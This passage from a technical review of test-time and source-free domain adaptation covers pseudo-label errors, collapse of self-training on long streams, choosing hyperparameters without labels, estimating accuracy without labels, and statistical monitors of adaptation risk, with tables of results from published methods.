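The choice of teacher made little difference on the standard sequence, but on longer sequences averaging only delayed the decline. A fixed teacher also makes errors, but they don't grow as adaptation continues. The student can still outperform the teacher because the two receive different versions of each image.

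The researchers then changed the teacher in four published methods and tested them on long streams. With averaged teachers, accuracy ended at least one point below direct transfer in 21 of 40 cases, compared with three for fixed teachers. The next table shows some of these results alongside the other remedies. AdaContrast is a published method that uses the contrastive loss. The last two columns use DomainNet-126, in which a model trained on photographs classifies other styles of picture. ImageNet-C and DomainNet-126 are each repeated 20 times.

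| Method | ImageNet-C, batches of 64 | CCC, batches of 64 | DomainNet-126, batches of 64 | DomainNet-126, batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 18.0 | 16.8 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 31.4 | 27.3 | 54.4 | 49.6 |
| TENT | 11.1 | 1.2 | 18.4 | 10.9 |
| EATA | 43.3 | 36.3 | 61.9 | 54.0 |
| SAR | 39.9 | 22.3 | 59.2 | 50.8 |
| RDumb | 41.7 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 51.5 |
| CoTTA, averaged teacher | 52.8 | 8.3 | 45.6 | 6.0 |
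| CoTTA, fixed teacher | 35.4 | 26.3 | 56.0 | 50.3 |
| AdaContrast, averaged teacher | 18.8 | 2.4 | 61.7 | 47.0 |
| AdaContrast, fixed teacher | 40.4 | 23.6 | 64.4 | 63.2 |

With batches of 64, EATA, SAR and RDumb all beat direct transfer on these three datasets. With batches of ten, all three methods fell below direct transfer on DomainNet-126. Re-estimation alone lost 5.1 points there, so most of the harm probably came from unreliable small-batch statistics, which none of the three methods addresses.

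A fixed teacher reduced CoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 35.4%, because the student couldn't move as far from the source model. But CoTTA's higher score was sensitive to the learning rate, and fell to 4.1% when the rate was ten times higher, compared with 25.7% for the fixed teacher. On CCC, the fixed teacher kept CoTTA and AdaContrast from collapsing, but both still did worse than re-estimating the statistics without any training, so preventing collapse was not enough to make the training worthwhile.

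The two studies of long streams disagree about CIFAR-10-C. In the RDumb study, TENT didn't collapse even after 100 million images. Sójka and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to 20.1% on 20 repetitions, compared with 56.5% for direct transfer. Differences in the networks or training settings may explain the disagreement, but neither study tested them directly. In these experiments, TENT often collapses on long streams, but not always.

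### The same pattern in language models

Researchers have also trained language models to reason by rewarding low entropy, and performance often rises and then falls in a similar way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained a three-billion-parameter model this way, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 64.9% to 77.1% in 20 steps. By step 40 the training had collapsed. Much of the early gain came from putting answers in the required format. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that performance rose and then fell with all five rewards they computed from a model's own outputs. The two entropy-based rewards led to repetitive text. However, training on the majority answer stayed stable when He and colleagues used no more than 128 problems, and a model specialised in mathematics mostly kept improving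 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that models that were confident at the start never collapsed. The evidence on models already trained to follow instructions is mixed. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains for several families of them, while the one that Zhang and colleagues tested got worse from the start on two of three benchmarks. Wrong answers also seem to matter more than in the image experiment. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that excluding wrong answers stabilised the performance of a model trained on its own majority answers.

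## Wrong pseudo-labels and when self-training amplifies them

In self-training, a model learns from its own predictions, called pseudo-labels. A model that fits these labels perfectly is exactly as accurate as they are, so self-training can raise accuracy only if the model fails to reproduce some of the wrong labels. If it fails to reproduce correct labels instead, accuracy falls, and new labels made by the worse model can lower it further.

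Early in training, a network's predictions often differ from its training labels. Yi, Xu and colleagues (2023) used source models to label the target images of several benchmarks, then trained networks on those labels (*When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels*). During the first few batches, the networks were more accurate than the labels. With further training, they also learned the labels' mistakes, and their accuracy fell back to that of the labels.

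Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) show in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* that a model trained on its own hard labels can minimise the loss by keeping every prediction and becoming more confident. Regularisation prevents this by limiting how closely the network can fit its training labels. If the model is instead trained on its own soft labels, and these stay fixed during training, it already has the lowest possible loss before anything changes.

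### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a model labels 60% of truck photographs correctly. If its errors are random, the other 40% are scattered among classes such as cars, trains and buses, and "truck" is still the most common label for every kind of truck. If its errors are systematic, it might label every truck seen from the side as a bus, and a network trained on these labels can learn that rule as easily as a correct one.

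A source model's errors tend to be systematic. *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation* (2026) points out that one fixed classifier produces all the labels, so the errors come from the difference between the domains rather than from chance. Confusion between two classes can also be one-sided. According to *Closing the Confusion Loop* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a model may mistake trucks for buses but rarely buses for trucks, for example because it saw more training images of one class.

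The next table uses invented numbers for illustration. The target images form ten equally sized clusters, each containing a single class, and training gives every image the most common pseudo-label in its cluster.

| Pseudo-labels before training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Seven clusters 60% correct; three 40% correct, with one shared wrong label | 54% | 70% |
| Four clusters 60% correct; six 40% correct, with one shared wrong label | 48% | 40% |
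| Four clusters 90% correct; six 45% correct, with one shared wrong label | 63% | 40% |
| Four clusters 60% correct; six 40% correct, with the errors spread evenly over three classes | 48% | 100% |

The outcome depends on which label is most common in each cluster, not on the average starting accuracy. In the first row, the starting accuracy is 0.7 · 60% + 0.3 · 40% = 54%. Training then makes seven clusters entirely correct and the other three entirely wrong. The third row starts with the highest accuracy but loses 23 points, because the wrong label has a narrow majority in six clusters. The second and fourth rows start with the same accuracy, but in the fourth no single wrong label outnumbers the right one.

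On VisDA-C, self-training with a safeguard that Yi and colleagues added raised accuracy on knives from 6.3% to 97.1%, while accuracy on trucks fell from 8.0% to 4.3%. With 12 classes, the most common label among the knives must cover at least 8.3% of them, so the correct label, at 6.3%, can't have been the most common at the start. A single vote among the labels would therefore not have corrected the errors, and the network's features and predictions must have improved in stages.

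### Conditions under which correct labels spread

In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove that self-training corrects errors under two conditions on the data. They call two images neighbours if small alterations, such as crops, can turn both into the same picture.

The first condition, expansion, requires every small group of images from a class to have many neighbours in that class. If V is a group that makes up at most a fraction a of class i, and N(V) is the group together with its neighbours, then

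P_i(N(V)) ≥ min(c · P_i(V), 1)

where P_i is the share of class i and c is the expansion factor. The other condition, separation, allows such alterations to change the true class of only a small fraction μ of images.

Suppose 100 images in a class have wrong pseudo-labels and c is 4. These images and their neighbours total at least 400, so at least 300 of the neighbours have correct pseudo-labels. The training objective in the proof penalises a model for disagreeing with the pseudo-labels and for giving neighbours different labels. A model that gives all 400 images the wrong label disagrees with 300 pseudo-labels, while one that gives them all the right label disagrees with only 100 and so receives a smaller penalty.

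The full theorem requires fewer than a third of the labels in each class to be wrong and an expansion factor above 3. Let ā be the largest share of wrong labels in any class, and now let c be the smaller of 1/ā and the expansion factor. Then

error after training ≤ 2/(c − 1) · error of the pseudo-labels + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

If at most 20% of the pseudo-labels in any class are wrong and the expansion factor is 6, then c is 5, and the error after training is at most half the pseudo-labels' error, plus 2.5μ. At c = 3, the first term would equal the pseudo-labels' error, so the theorem would no longer guarantee an improvement.

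These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The source model that Yi and colleagues used on VisDA-C mislabelled more than a third of the images in nine of the 12 classes, yet self-training raised average class accuracy from 46.6% to 74.6%. The guarantee doesn't cover TENT or SHOT, which minimise different losses.

Natural shifts can violate every assumption of the theorem. Expansion fails if a class has disconnected parts, such as a bird species' songs and calls. If a model mislabels every call, correctly labelled songs can't correct it. Separation fails if two classes look almost the same, as some aircraft models do. The theorem also assumes one true label per example, which excludes overlapping birdsong. The limit of one third is hard to meet for classes with little training data, such as many of the species at Hawai'i, where pseudo-labelling was most harmful.

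### Gradual and abrupt shifts

Self-training has a better chance if the data change in small steps. Kumar and colleagues analyse linear classifiers whose weight vector has a length of at most R. This regularisation aims to keep examples at least 1/R from the boundary, so a smaller R makes it stronger. If the examples of each class move by at most ρ, with ρ smaller than 1/R, most of them stay on the correct side and receive correct pseudo-labels. One round of self-training then satisfies

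new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · old loss + loss of the best classifier + sampling error

This bound assumes that the class proportions don't change. Each step multiplies the old loss in the bound by at least 2, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Kumar and colleagues construct cases in which the loss itself grows that fast. Even without a shift, self-training can double the loss.

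Adapting directly to a distant target can be worse. In another constructed case, a classifier that is perfect on the source domain gets every example wrong after two small shifts. Self-training on the final domain alone then corrects none of these errors, because all the pseudo-labels are wrong.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the idea on images. In one task, the source was nearly upright handwritten digits and the target was digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. The other task was to classify the gender of American high school seniors from their portraits, with portraits from 1905 to 1935 as the source and from 1969 to 1973 as the target. Unlabelled images covered the angles or years in between. The table shows accuracy in percent.

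| Task | Direct transfer | Self-training on the target only | Self-training on all unlabelled images at once | Self-training in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 31.9 | 33.0 | 38.0 | 87.9 |
| Portraits | 75.3 | 76.9 | 78.9 | 83.8 |

Direct self-training gained less than two points on each task, which is within the uncertainty of the repeated runs. Self-training on the intermediate sets in order gained 56 points on the digits, but this gain depended on the individual images changing gradually. When the intermediate sets contained a growing share of fully rotated digits instead of digits at intermediate angles, the final accuracy was only 33.5%.

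Most source-free benchmarks have no intermediate data between the source and the target. For example, there is no natural sequence of pictures that runs from photographs to sketches. A camera lens that slowly gets dirty would produce a gradual shift, but the class proportions might change over the same months.

### Why noise-robust losses may not be enough

Losses designed for data that people have labelled imperfectly usually assume that, for every image, the correct label is more likely than any other. Yi and colleagues prove that a source model's labels can violate this assumption, using an example in which two classes shift by the same amount.

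Suppose two classes are centred on −2 and +2 along one feature, each with a variance of 1, and the source boundary is at 0. In the target domain, both classes move up by 3, to +1 and +5. The source model assigns about 84% of the lower class to the upper one. Near +1, more than 99.9% of the target examples belong to the lower class, but the model labels all of them as upper. Yi and colleagues call this label noise "unbounded" because the error rate in such a region can approach 100%.

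A noise-robust loss reduces the influence of labels that conflict with the rest of the data. Around +1 almost all the labels agree, so the loss has no conflict to detect. In experiments by Yi and colleagues, three such losses did better than the ordinary loss when networks trained directly on the source model's labels, but they added little to SHOT and NRC.

Unbounded noise doesn't always make self-training fail. If the two classes had moved up by only 1, about 88% of the examples near +0.5 would belong to the lower class, and the source model would still mislabel all of that 88%. But it would mislabel only 16% of the lower class overall, so spreading the majority label would correct the errors. The proof also relies on every example moving by the same amount in the same direction, which *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation* notes is a special case.

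Yi and colleagues' own safeguard is early-learning regularisation (ELR), an existing technique that preserves the good predictions from the start of training. For each image it keeps a running average ȳ of the predicted probabilities p and adds a term to the loss:

ȳ ← βȳ + (1 − β)p  and  extra loss = log(1 − ȳ · p)

The extra loss is low when the current prediction agrees with the running average. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with ELR. G-SFDA, like NRC, uses the predictions for similar images.

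| Method | VisDA-C, class average | VisDA-C, trucks only | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, then self-training with ELR | 46.6 → 74.6 | 8.0 → 4.3 | 61.0 → 73.8 |
| SHOT | 82.9 → 84.1 | 58.2 → 48.2 | 77.7 → 79.7 |
| G-SFDA | 84.8 → 86.4 | 43.7 → 34.5 | 72.8 → 74.6 |
| NRC | 85.4 → 85.8 | 60.2 → 58.6 | 76.4 → 79.4 |

ELR raised every average but lowered accuracy on trucks in all four cases. If a network misclassifies trucks as buses from the start, ELR preserves that error because it preserves the network's early predictions. Timing also matters, because the networks learned the source model's mistakes within a few batches, much faster than they usually learn human labelling errors. A competing method that corrected the labels once per epoch did significantly worse than ELR.

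### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold removes wrong labels if more confident predictions are still right more often after the shift. The model doesn't have to be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, because the exact confidence values matter less than their order. Suppose predictions with 95% confidence are right only 70% of the time, and those with 60% confidence only 40% of the time. The model is overconfident, but keeping only its more confident predictions still gives more accurate labels.

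A model can stay calibrated under covariate shift. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that calibration carries over to the target domain if inputs with the same predicted probabilities have, on average, the same true class probabilities in both domains. But real shifts often violate this condition.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 frozen image networks, each with a small trained classifier on top, on satellite and aerial images with simulated clouds. On two datasets of ordinary colour images, heavy cloud raised the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.023 to 0.44 for networks pretrained on images of the Earth and from 0.024 to 0.25 for general-purpose networks. At the highest cloud severity, average accuracy was 0.15, but nearly all predictions still passed the confidence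 threshold for acceptance. Pseudo-labelling with such a threshold would have meant training mostly on wrong labels. Clouds that hide the ground are an extreme case, though, because the image may no longer contain enough information to identify the class.

Other evidence on ranking examples by confidence is mixed. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) found that rejecting uncertain predictions worked less well for ImageNet classifiers on shifted data, but that the classifiers' lower accuracy could explain the decline. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that classifiers became confidently wrong as the shift grew, in tests that included cancer images from a different hospital.

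Temperature scaling, the usual remedy for overconfidence, divides all the class scores by one number. In the same 2025 study, it improved calibration but not the choice of which predictions to accept. It also needs labelled target examples to set that number, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that unsupervised adaptation has none.

A confidence threshold that removes mostly wrong labels can still leave too few examples of some classes. Suppose the target data contains 500 cars and 500 trucks, and 80% of the cars but only 5% of the trucks pass the threshold. The training set then has 400 cars and 25 trucks, so trucks fall from half of the data to 6%. Training on this set may make the model less confident about trucks, so fewer would pass in the next round. *Domain-Adaptive Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Image Classification* (2026) accounts for this selection bias in its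 error analysis, along with the trade-off between cleaner labels and fewer examples.

One response is to track the model's average confidence in each class, then raise it for weak classes and lower it for overconfident ones, as *A Multi-View Consistency Framework with Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) does. However, low confidence can also mean that a class is absent. Almost all of the model's species were absent from each bird site, so raising their probabilities could have created false labels.

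### How many predictions adaptation repairs and destroys

A change in accuracy is the difference between the errors that adaptation corrects and the new errors it introduces. In *ProCal*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the new errors on one Office-Home task, from art to clip art. Their forgetting rate is the share of images that the source model classified correctly and the adapted model got wrong. They compared SHOT with AaD, a method that makes predictions more alike for neighbouring images and less alike for others.

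| Measurement | SHOT | AaD |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting rate late in training | about 10% | about 10.5%, after a peak of 13.7% |
| Images with an entirely wrong training signal | above 42% | above 39% |
| Accuracy, starting from 44.6% | 57.3% | 57.9% |

Both methods helped a great deal even though about two in five images had a wrong training signal throughout. The figures also make it possible to estimate the number of repairs. If a is the source model's accuracy, f the forgetting rate and r the share of its errors that adaptation corrects, the change in accuracy is

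Δ = (1 − a) r − a f

Forgetting lowered SHOT's accuracy by about 0.446 · 10% = 4.5 percentage points. Accuracy still rose by 12.7 points overall, so SHOT must have gained about 17.2 points by correcting 31% of the source model's mistakes, almost four for every correct prediction it made wrong.

The same rates would hurt a more accurate source model. At 90% accuracy, adaptation would repair 3.1 points of wrong predictions and undo 9.0 points of correct ones, a net loss of 5.9 points. Such a model would probably forget less, but it also has fewer errors to repair. To break even at 90% accuracy, the repair rate has to be nine times the forgetting rate.

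To reduce forgetting, ProCal adds the source model's original predictions and the current model's predictions to those of the neighbours. It raised average accuracy from 56.0% to 72.8% over the 12 tasks of DomainNet-126. But in tests on Office-31 and Office-Home, leaving out the source predictions lowered average accuracy by only half a point, so most of ProCal's gain on those datasets came from other parts of the method.

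In the same comparison, NRC averaged 47.2% on DomainNet-126, almost nine points below direct transfer, and did worse than the source model on all 12 tasks. In Yi and colleagues' tests on DomainNet, however, NRC gained more than 15 points. The source models differed, and the settings may have too, but Zheng and colleagues do not explain NRC's poor result.

### What information the remedies add

Centroid and neighbour labels, unlike a single prediction, use the positions of the target images relative to one another. This can correct an isolated mistake, as in SHOT and NOTELA. But the positions come from the source model's features. If trucks lie among buses in that feature space, the nearest centroid and the nearest neighbours will also give the wrong label. Yi and colleagues examined the nearest neighbours of VisDA-C images before adaptation and found that, in every class, a large share of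 them had predictions that differed from the central image's true label. Some of these misleading neighbours had confidence scores above 0.75.

Soft labels preserve the model's uncertainty, though they add no outside information. Whether they help depends on the rest of the method. In the experiments on rotated digits, soft labels reduced the accuracy of gradual self-training from 83.8% to 44.1%. NOTELA did better with soft labels, probably because its noise and neighbour term make the labels differ from the student's own predictions, so training on them still changes the student.

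A slowly changing teacher brings in the model's earlier predictions, which can keep good labels from getting worse. A completely fixed teacher prevented much of the decline on long streams. Neither kind of teacher can correct the source model's original mistakes. Slower averaging can also hurt. ELR, which averages predictions instead of parameters, got worse results at the slowest setting tested, β = 0.99, because the predictions changed too quickly for the average to follow.

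A vision-language model such as CLIP is trained on different data, so its labels can correct errors that the source model and its features share. The benefit depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Suppose that, with ten classes, the source model is right on 60% of images and the vision-language model on 70%. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, they agree on about 43% of the images, and about 97% of those shared labels are correct. If the source model instead repeats every mistake of the vision-language model, they agree on 90% of the images, but only two thirds of the shared labels are correct, so keeping only the labels they agree on removes few errors.

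Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior*, found CLIP's unadapted predictions unsatisfactory because CLIP isn't specialised for the task. Their method, DIFO++, first adjusts CLIP's prompts to increase the mutual information between its predictions and those of the model being adapted. It then trains that model on combined predictions, concentrating on ambiguous images between clusters. Tang and colleagues argue that methods that rely too heavily on easy images amplify the labelling errors in them. A high confidence threshold has the same risk because it discards most of the ambiguous images and leaves mostly easy ones.

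Adjusting the two models to each other can also spread the source model's mistakes to CLIP. The method in *Closing the Confusion Loop* is meant to prevent this. It finds pairs of classes that the source model confuses and gives CLIP descriptions such as "a truck that looks like a bus". An image that matches this description counts as a truck. CLIP can still misclassify such images, and it helps little if its training data covered the target domain poorly or if the target data aren't images (bird recordings, for example).

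When adaptation uses a vision-language model, a fair comparison should also include that model's unadapted accuracy. The adapted model may beat direct transfer only because the vision-language model was better to begin with, in which case the user could have run the vision-language model directly.

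## Can anyone tell without labels whether adapting will help?

A source model and its adapted version can differ in accuracy only through the examples on which their predictions differ. If they disagree on a fraction d of the target data, and on those examples the adapted model is right a fraction a of the time and the source model a fraction s, then

Δ = d (a − s)

Comparing the two models' answers gives d, the share of images on which they disagree, without any labels. The change in accuracy, Δ, can't be larger than d in either direction, so models that disagree on 3% of the images differ in accuracy by at most three points. But whether Δ is positive or negative depends on a and s, and measuring those requires labels.

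### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

In a task with two classes, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. If the adapted model is right on all of these examples, adaptation raises accuracy by d, the fraction of examples on which the models disagree. If the source model is right on all of them, adaptation lowers accuracy by d. Only the labels differ between these two cases. The images are the same, and so are the predictions, entropies and features that the models compute from them. Any rule that decides without labels whether to adapt will therefore make the same decision in both cases, and it will be wrong in one. For example, a rule that never adapts avoids the loss in the second case but misses the gain in the first. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the probability of adapting is the same in both cases.

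The argument assumes that both worlds are possible, and the earlier flu example shows that both can be realistic. At first, 10% of patients had flu and the rest had colds. Of all patients, 26% had a fever, and a patient with a fever had flu with probability 0.31. The best classifier therefore predicted "cold" for everyone. Now the share of patients with a fever rises to 50%, and an adapted model starts to predict "flu" for every patient with a fever. The table compares two explanations for the rise.

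| What happened | Fever patients who have flu | Source model's accuracy | Adapted model's accuracy | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu spread to half of all patients (label shift) | 80% | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| Another clinic began to refer its patients with fevers (covariate shift) | 31% | 83% | 64% | −19 |

The unlabelled fever readings are the same in both rows. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. For an arbitrary classifier, target accuracy can be determined only if the source distribution, the unlabelled target distribution and the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible p(y|x) for the target. Someone who knew that p(y|x) would also know the best classifier, so in general measuring accuracy without labels is as hard as solving the task.

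Access to the labelled source data doesn't remove the problem. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied learners that have such data as well as unlabelled target data. They considered three assumptions:

1. The source and target inputs have similar distributions.
2. Some classifier in the class under consideration has low error on both domains.
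3. The shift is a covariate shift.

If either of the first two assumptions fails, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed without target labels, even if the remaining assumptions hold. Ben David and colleagues also examined reweighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target data. They found pairs of tasks that the learner can't distinguish, even though reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly worsens it in the other.

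The usual reply is that real shifts are not arbitrary. A doctor who knows that flu is going round has good reason to assume label shift, which rules out the second row of the table. Garg and colleagues point out that accuracy can be estimated under either label shift or covariate shift by reweighting the labelled source examples to suit the shift. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings in which unlabelled target examples provably help learning, but they also show that the number needed can grow without limit even under very strong assumptions.

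This reply is sound, but the guarantee holds only if the assumption behind it is true. Evidence for the assumption usually has to come from outside the unlabelled data, for example from knowledge of the season or the camera. The impossibility results also don't establish how often adaptation fails in practice. A rule of thumb could work on most real shifts without any guarantee, so its value has to be tested.

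### How much the settings matter

Deciding whether to adapt usually also means choosing settings for the method. Zhao and colleagues ran TENT and SHOT on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, using five learning rates and one to five update steps per batch. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of these combinations.

| Learning rate | TENT, 1 step | TENT, 5 steps | SHOT, 1 step | SHOT, 5 steps |
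|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 67.2 | 72.5 | 72.8 | 70.7 |
| 0.001 | 69.6 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 61.0 |
| 0.005 | 73.3 | 33.7 | 57.8 | 43.9 |
| 0.01 | 66.7 | 30.5 | 25.3 | 22.6 |
| 0.05 | 26.7 | 19.4 | 10.8 | 11.5 |

Over the whole grid, TENT's accuracy ranged from 14.5% to 73.7%, and SHOT's ranged from 9.7%, about chance, to 74.1%. These gaps of 59.2 and 64.4 points are between the best and worst settings, so they overstate the loss relative to direct transfer.

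The learning rate and the number of steps per batch also interact. At a learning rate of 0.005, TENT comes close to its best result with one step per batch, but five steps cut its accuracy by more than half. With TENT's best combination, five steps at 0.001, SHOT scores 13 points below its own best.

Even true labels don't make the choice easy in online adaptation. As in their episodic protocol, Zhao and colleagues used labels to pick SHOT's most accurate version on each batch, but they carried that version into the next batch instead of resetting the model. Accuracy was higher for the first several batches and then dropped quickly. The version that does best on the current batch may have overfit that batch, making it a poor starting point for later images. TENT and NOTE had the same problem. Someone choosing settings therefore has to judge them over a long stretch of the stream.

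### Why tuning on a stand-in may not carry over

A common solution is to tune on a different dataset that has labels. The bird study tuned on its High Sierras recordings, and the settings that helped pseudo-labelling there made it fail on the Hawai'i data. Boudiaf and colleagues had reported the same difficulty when they introduced LAME.

A good learning rate depends on how far the model has to move, how many updates it will make and how its batches are composed. A stand-in dataset with a milder shift, a shorter stream or better-mixed classes can therefore favour settings that are too aggressive for the target. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) found in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* that a longer stream alone can make settings chosen on a stand-in fail. With settings chosen on ImageNet-C, TENT reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, almost as high as with the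 best settings. When they repeated the same test images ten times, the settings chosen on ImageNet-C gave 28.7%, while the best ones gave 60.4%.

### Substitutes for labels

Other selection rules use the target data but replace accuracy with something that needs no labels. Cygert and colleagues compared several of them on seven adaptation methods and five datasets, in batches of ten images. For most methods they tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, a setting that carries part of each update over into the next. Each rule then picked one combination. The rules included:

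- **Entropy:** choose the settings that give the most confident predictions.
- **Consistency:** choose the settings under which the model gives the most similar predictions for an image and an altered copy of it.
- **Source accuracy:** choose the settings that leave the adapted model most accurate on labelled source data.

The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent on the target data. "All labels" shows the best combination in the search.

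| Method and data | Direct transfer | Entropy | Consistency | Source accuracy | Stand-in dataset | 100 target labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, CIFAR-100-C | 53.6 | 5.3 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 59.6 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| TENT, ImageNet-C | 18.0 | 1.5 | 29.8 | 28.0 | 31.1 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| EATA, ImageNet-C | 18.0 | 2.0 | 23.4 | 28.9 | 14.6 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| AdaContrast, ImageNet-C | 18.0 | 33.3 | 3.9 | 33.3 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
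| TENT, DomainNet-126 | 54.7 | 8.2 | 52.1 | 49.9 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 52.2 |

Entropy is a very poor guide to whether TENT or EATA has helped, because both methods minimise it and a collapsed model's predictions have almost none. Consistency works fairly well for those two methods but fails for AdaContrast, which trains the model to treat altered copies of an input alike. If a method directly optimises a quantity, that quantity is not independent evidence of whether the method worked.

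Cygert and colleagues therefore suggest choosing settings by consistency for entropy-based methods and by neighbourhood density for consistency-based ones. Neighbourhood density measures whether images with similar features also get similar predictions. On ordinary streams, settings chosen this way usually came within a few points of the best. They did poorly on longer streams, where using neighbourhood density left AdaContrast with 7.4% accuracy on ImageNet-R.

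Choosing settings by source accuracy avoided collapse more reliably, but it requires the source data and tended to miss the best settings. Choosing them with 100 randomly selected target labels usually gave a result within one point of the best. The largest gap in the table is for EATA on ImageNet-C, which fell almost four points short.

In the last row, every combination of settings that Cygert and colleagues tried for TENT on DomainNet-126 did worse than direct transfer, so choosing the best of them could only reduce the harm. A selection procedure therefore needs the unchanged model among its candidates, but these rules would give a biased comparison. Selecting by entropy would almost always favour a more confident adapted model, while selecting by source accuracy would tend to favour the unchanged model because it was trained on source data.

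### Estimating accuracy from changed predictions

Another approach tries to estimate accuracy itself. *The Entropy Enigma*, by Press and colleagues, proposes counting label flips, which are predictions that change as the model adapts. The reasoning is that images the source model handles well already form clear clusters, so entropy minimisation changes few of their predictions. The method, called weighted flips, works as follows:

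1. Record the source model's predictions for 1,000 target images.
2. Adapt the model with RDumb for 1,000 steps.
3. Add up the flips, giving more weight to images on which the source model was more confident.
4. Convert the total into an accuracy with a curve fitted beforehand on labelled datasets.

For a standard 50-layer network on ImageNet classes, the curve is

estimated accuracy = 0.00036 W² − 0.32 W + 75.66

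where W is the weighted total. With no flips, the estimate is about 76%. With W = 100 it is about 47%. Over 23 datasets, which included noise, paintings and deliberately misleading images, the estimates were wrong by 5.75 points on average. The best competing method had an error of about eight points. The same curve also worked for several other networks.

This is accurate enough to distinguish an easy dataset from a very hard one, which is useful because adaptation has more errors to correct when the source model is doing badly. But it can't determine whether to adapt, because it estimates the source model's accuracy rather than the change from adaptation, and its average error of 5.75 points is larger than many of those changes. For example, TENT lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 by 5.1 points. A flip also shows only that the two models disagree about an image, not which one is right.

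Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, estimate the accuracy of the adapted model instead. They run it several times with random activations switched off and count how often the answer changes. The estimated error is

error ≈ (E/E_max)^(−3) · disagreement

where E is the entropy of the average prediction in the batch and E_max is its highest possible value. If 20% of the answers change and E is 80% of its maximum, the estimate is 0.8^(−3) · 20%, or about 39%. The correction is there because a collapsed model can give the same wrong answer every time, which would otherwise look like perfect accuracy.

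When Lee and colleagues adapted to each corruption separately, their accuracy estimate was off by an average of 5.1 points on CIFAR-10-C and 9.6 on ImageNet-C. They also tested a simpler method that uses the model's softmax confidence to estimate accuracy. For TENT on CIFAR-10-C, this simpler estimate was off by 6.3 points when the model restarted for each corruption and by 41.1 points when it adapted continuously, so it was least accurate in the setting where a warning would have been most useful.

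AETTA's correction treats a batch with few predicted classes as a sign of failure, but a motorway camera may record almost nothing but cars. On such a stream, the formula would underestimate the accuracy of a model that is working well.

### Monitors that warn of rising risk

A monitor watches a model during use and raises an alarm when its error seems too high. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed one for models that keep adapting. It compares two quantities: a lower bound L on the adapted model's average error so far, and an upper bound U on the source model's error on source data. The alarm goes off when

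L > U + tolerance

Most of the experiments used a tolerance of five percentage points. The bounds account for random variation at every point in the stream, so under the method's assumptions the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, here 20%.

To compute L without target labels, the monitor uses low confidence as a sign of error. But some low-confidence predictions are correct, so it subtracts the share of source examples on which the source model was uncertain but right. If 50% of target predictions fall below the confidence threshold and that share is 10%, the error is at least about 40%, before allowing for chance. TENT makes a model more confident over time, so the monitor recalculates the threshold after every update, using 1,000 labelled source examples.

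The monitor worked well in tests with four adaptation methods. It raised an alarm within 25 steps on ImageNet-C images with severe noise and raised none on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It also detected a collapse that Schirmer and colleagues caused by giving TENT a very high learning rate. The guarantee depends on low confidence being about as informative on the target data as on the source data. This held in nearly all their tests, but they needed target labels to check it.

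The monitor's main limitation for deciding whether to adapt is that it checks whether the adapted model is much worse than the source model was on source data, not whether it is worse than direct transfer. These invented error rates show how the two comparisons can differ.

| Situation | Source model on source data | Direct transfer on target data | Adapted model on target data | Alarm at 5 points' tolerance? |
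|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation helps on hard data | 20% | 60% | 40% | Yes |
| Adaptation harms on easy data | 20% | 20% | 24% | No |

In the first row, someone who responded to the alarm by going back to the source model would make half as many errors again.

### How a self-monitored model can break its own guarantee

Statistical guarantees also require conditions on the data stream, and an adapting model can easily violate them. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this in forecasting, where the true values become known later and can serve as labels. Their adapter corrects a frozen model's forecasts, and a monitor tracks the same forecast errors that the adapter learns from.

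The monitor tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets that something has changed. It ranks each new error among the earlier ones, and the wealth grows when new errors keep ranking unusually high. If nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. This bound holds only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same errors is equally likely.

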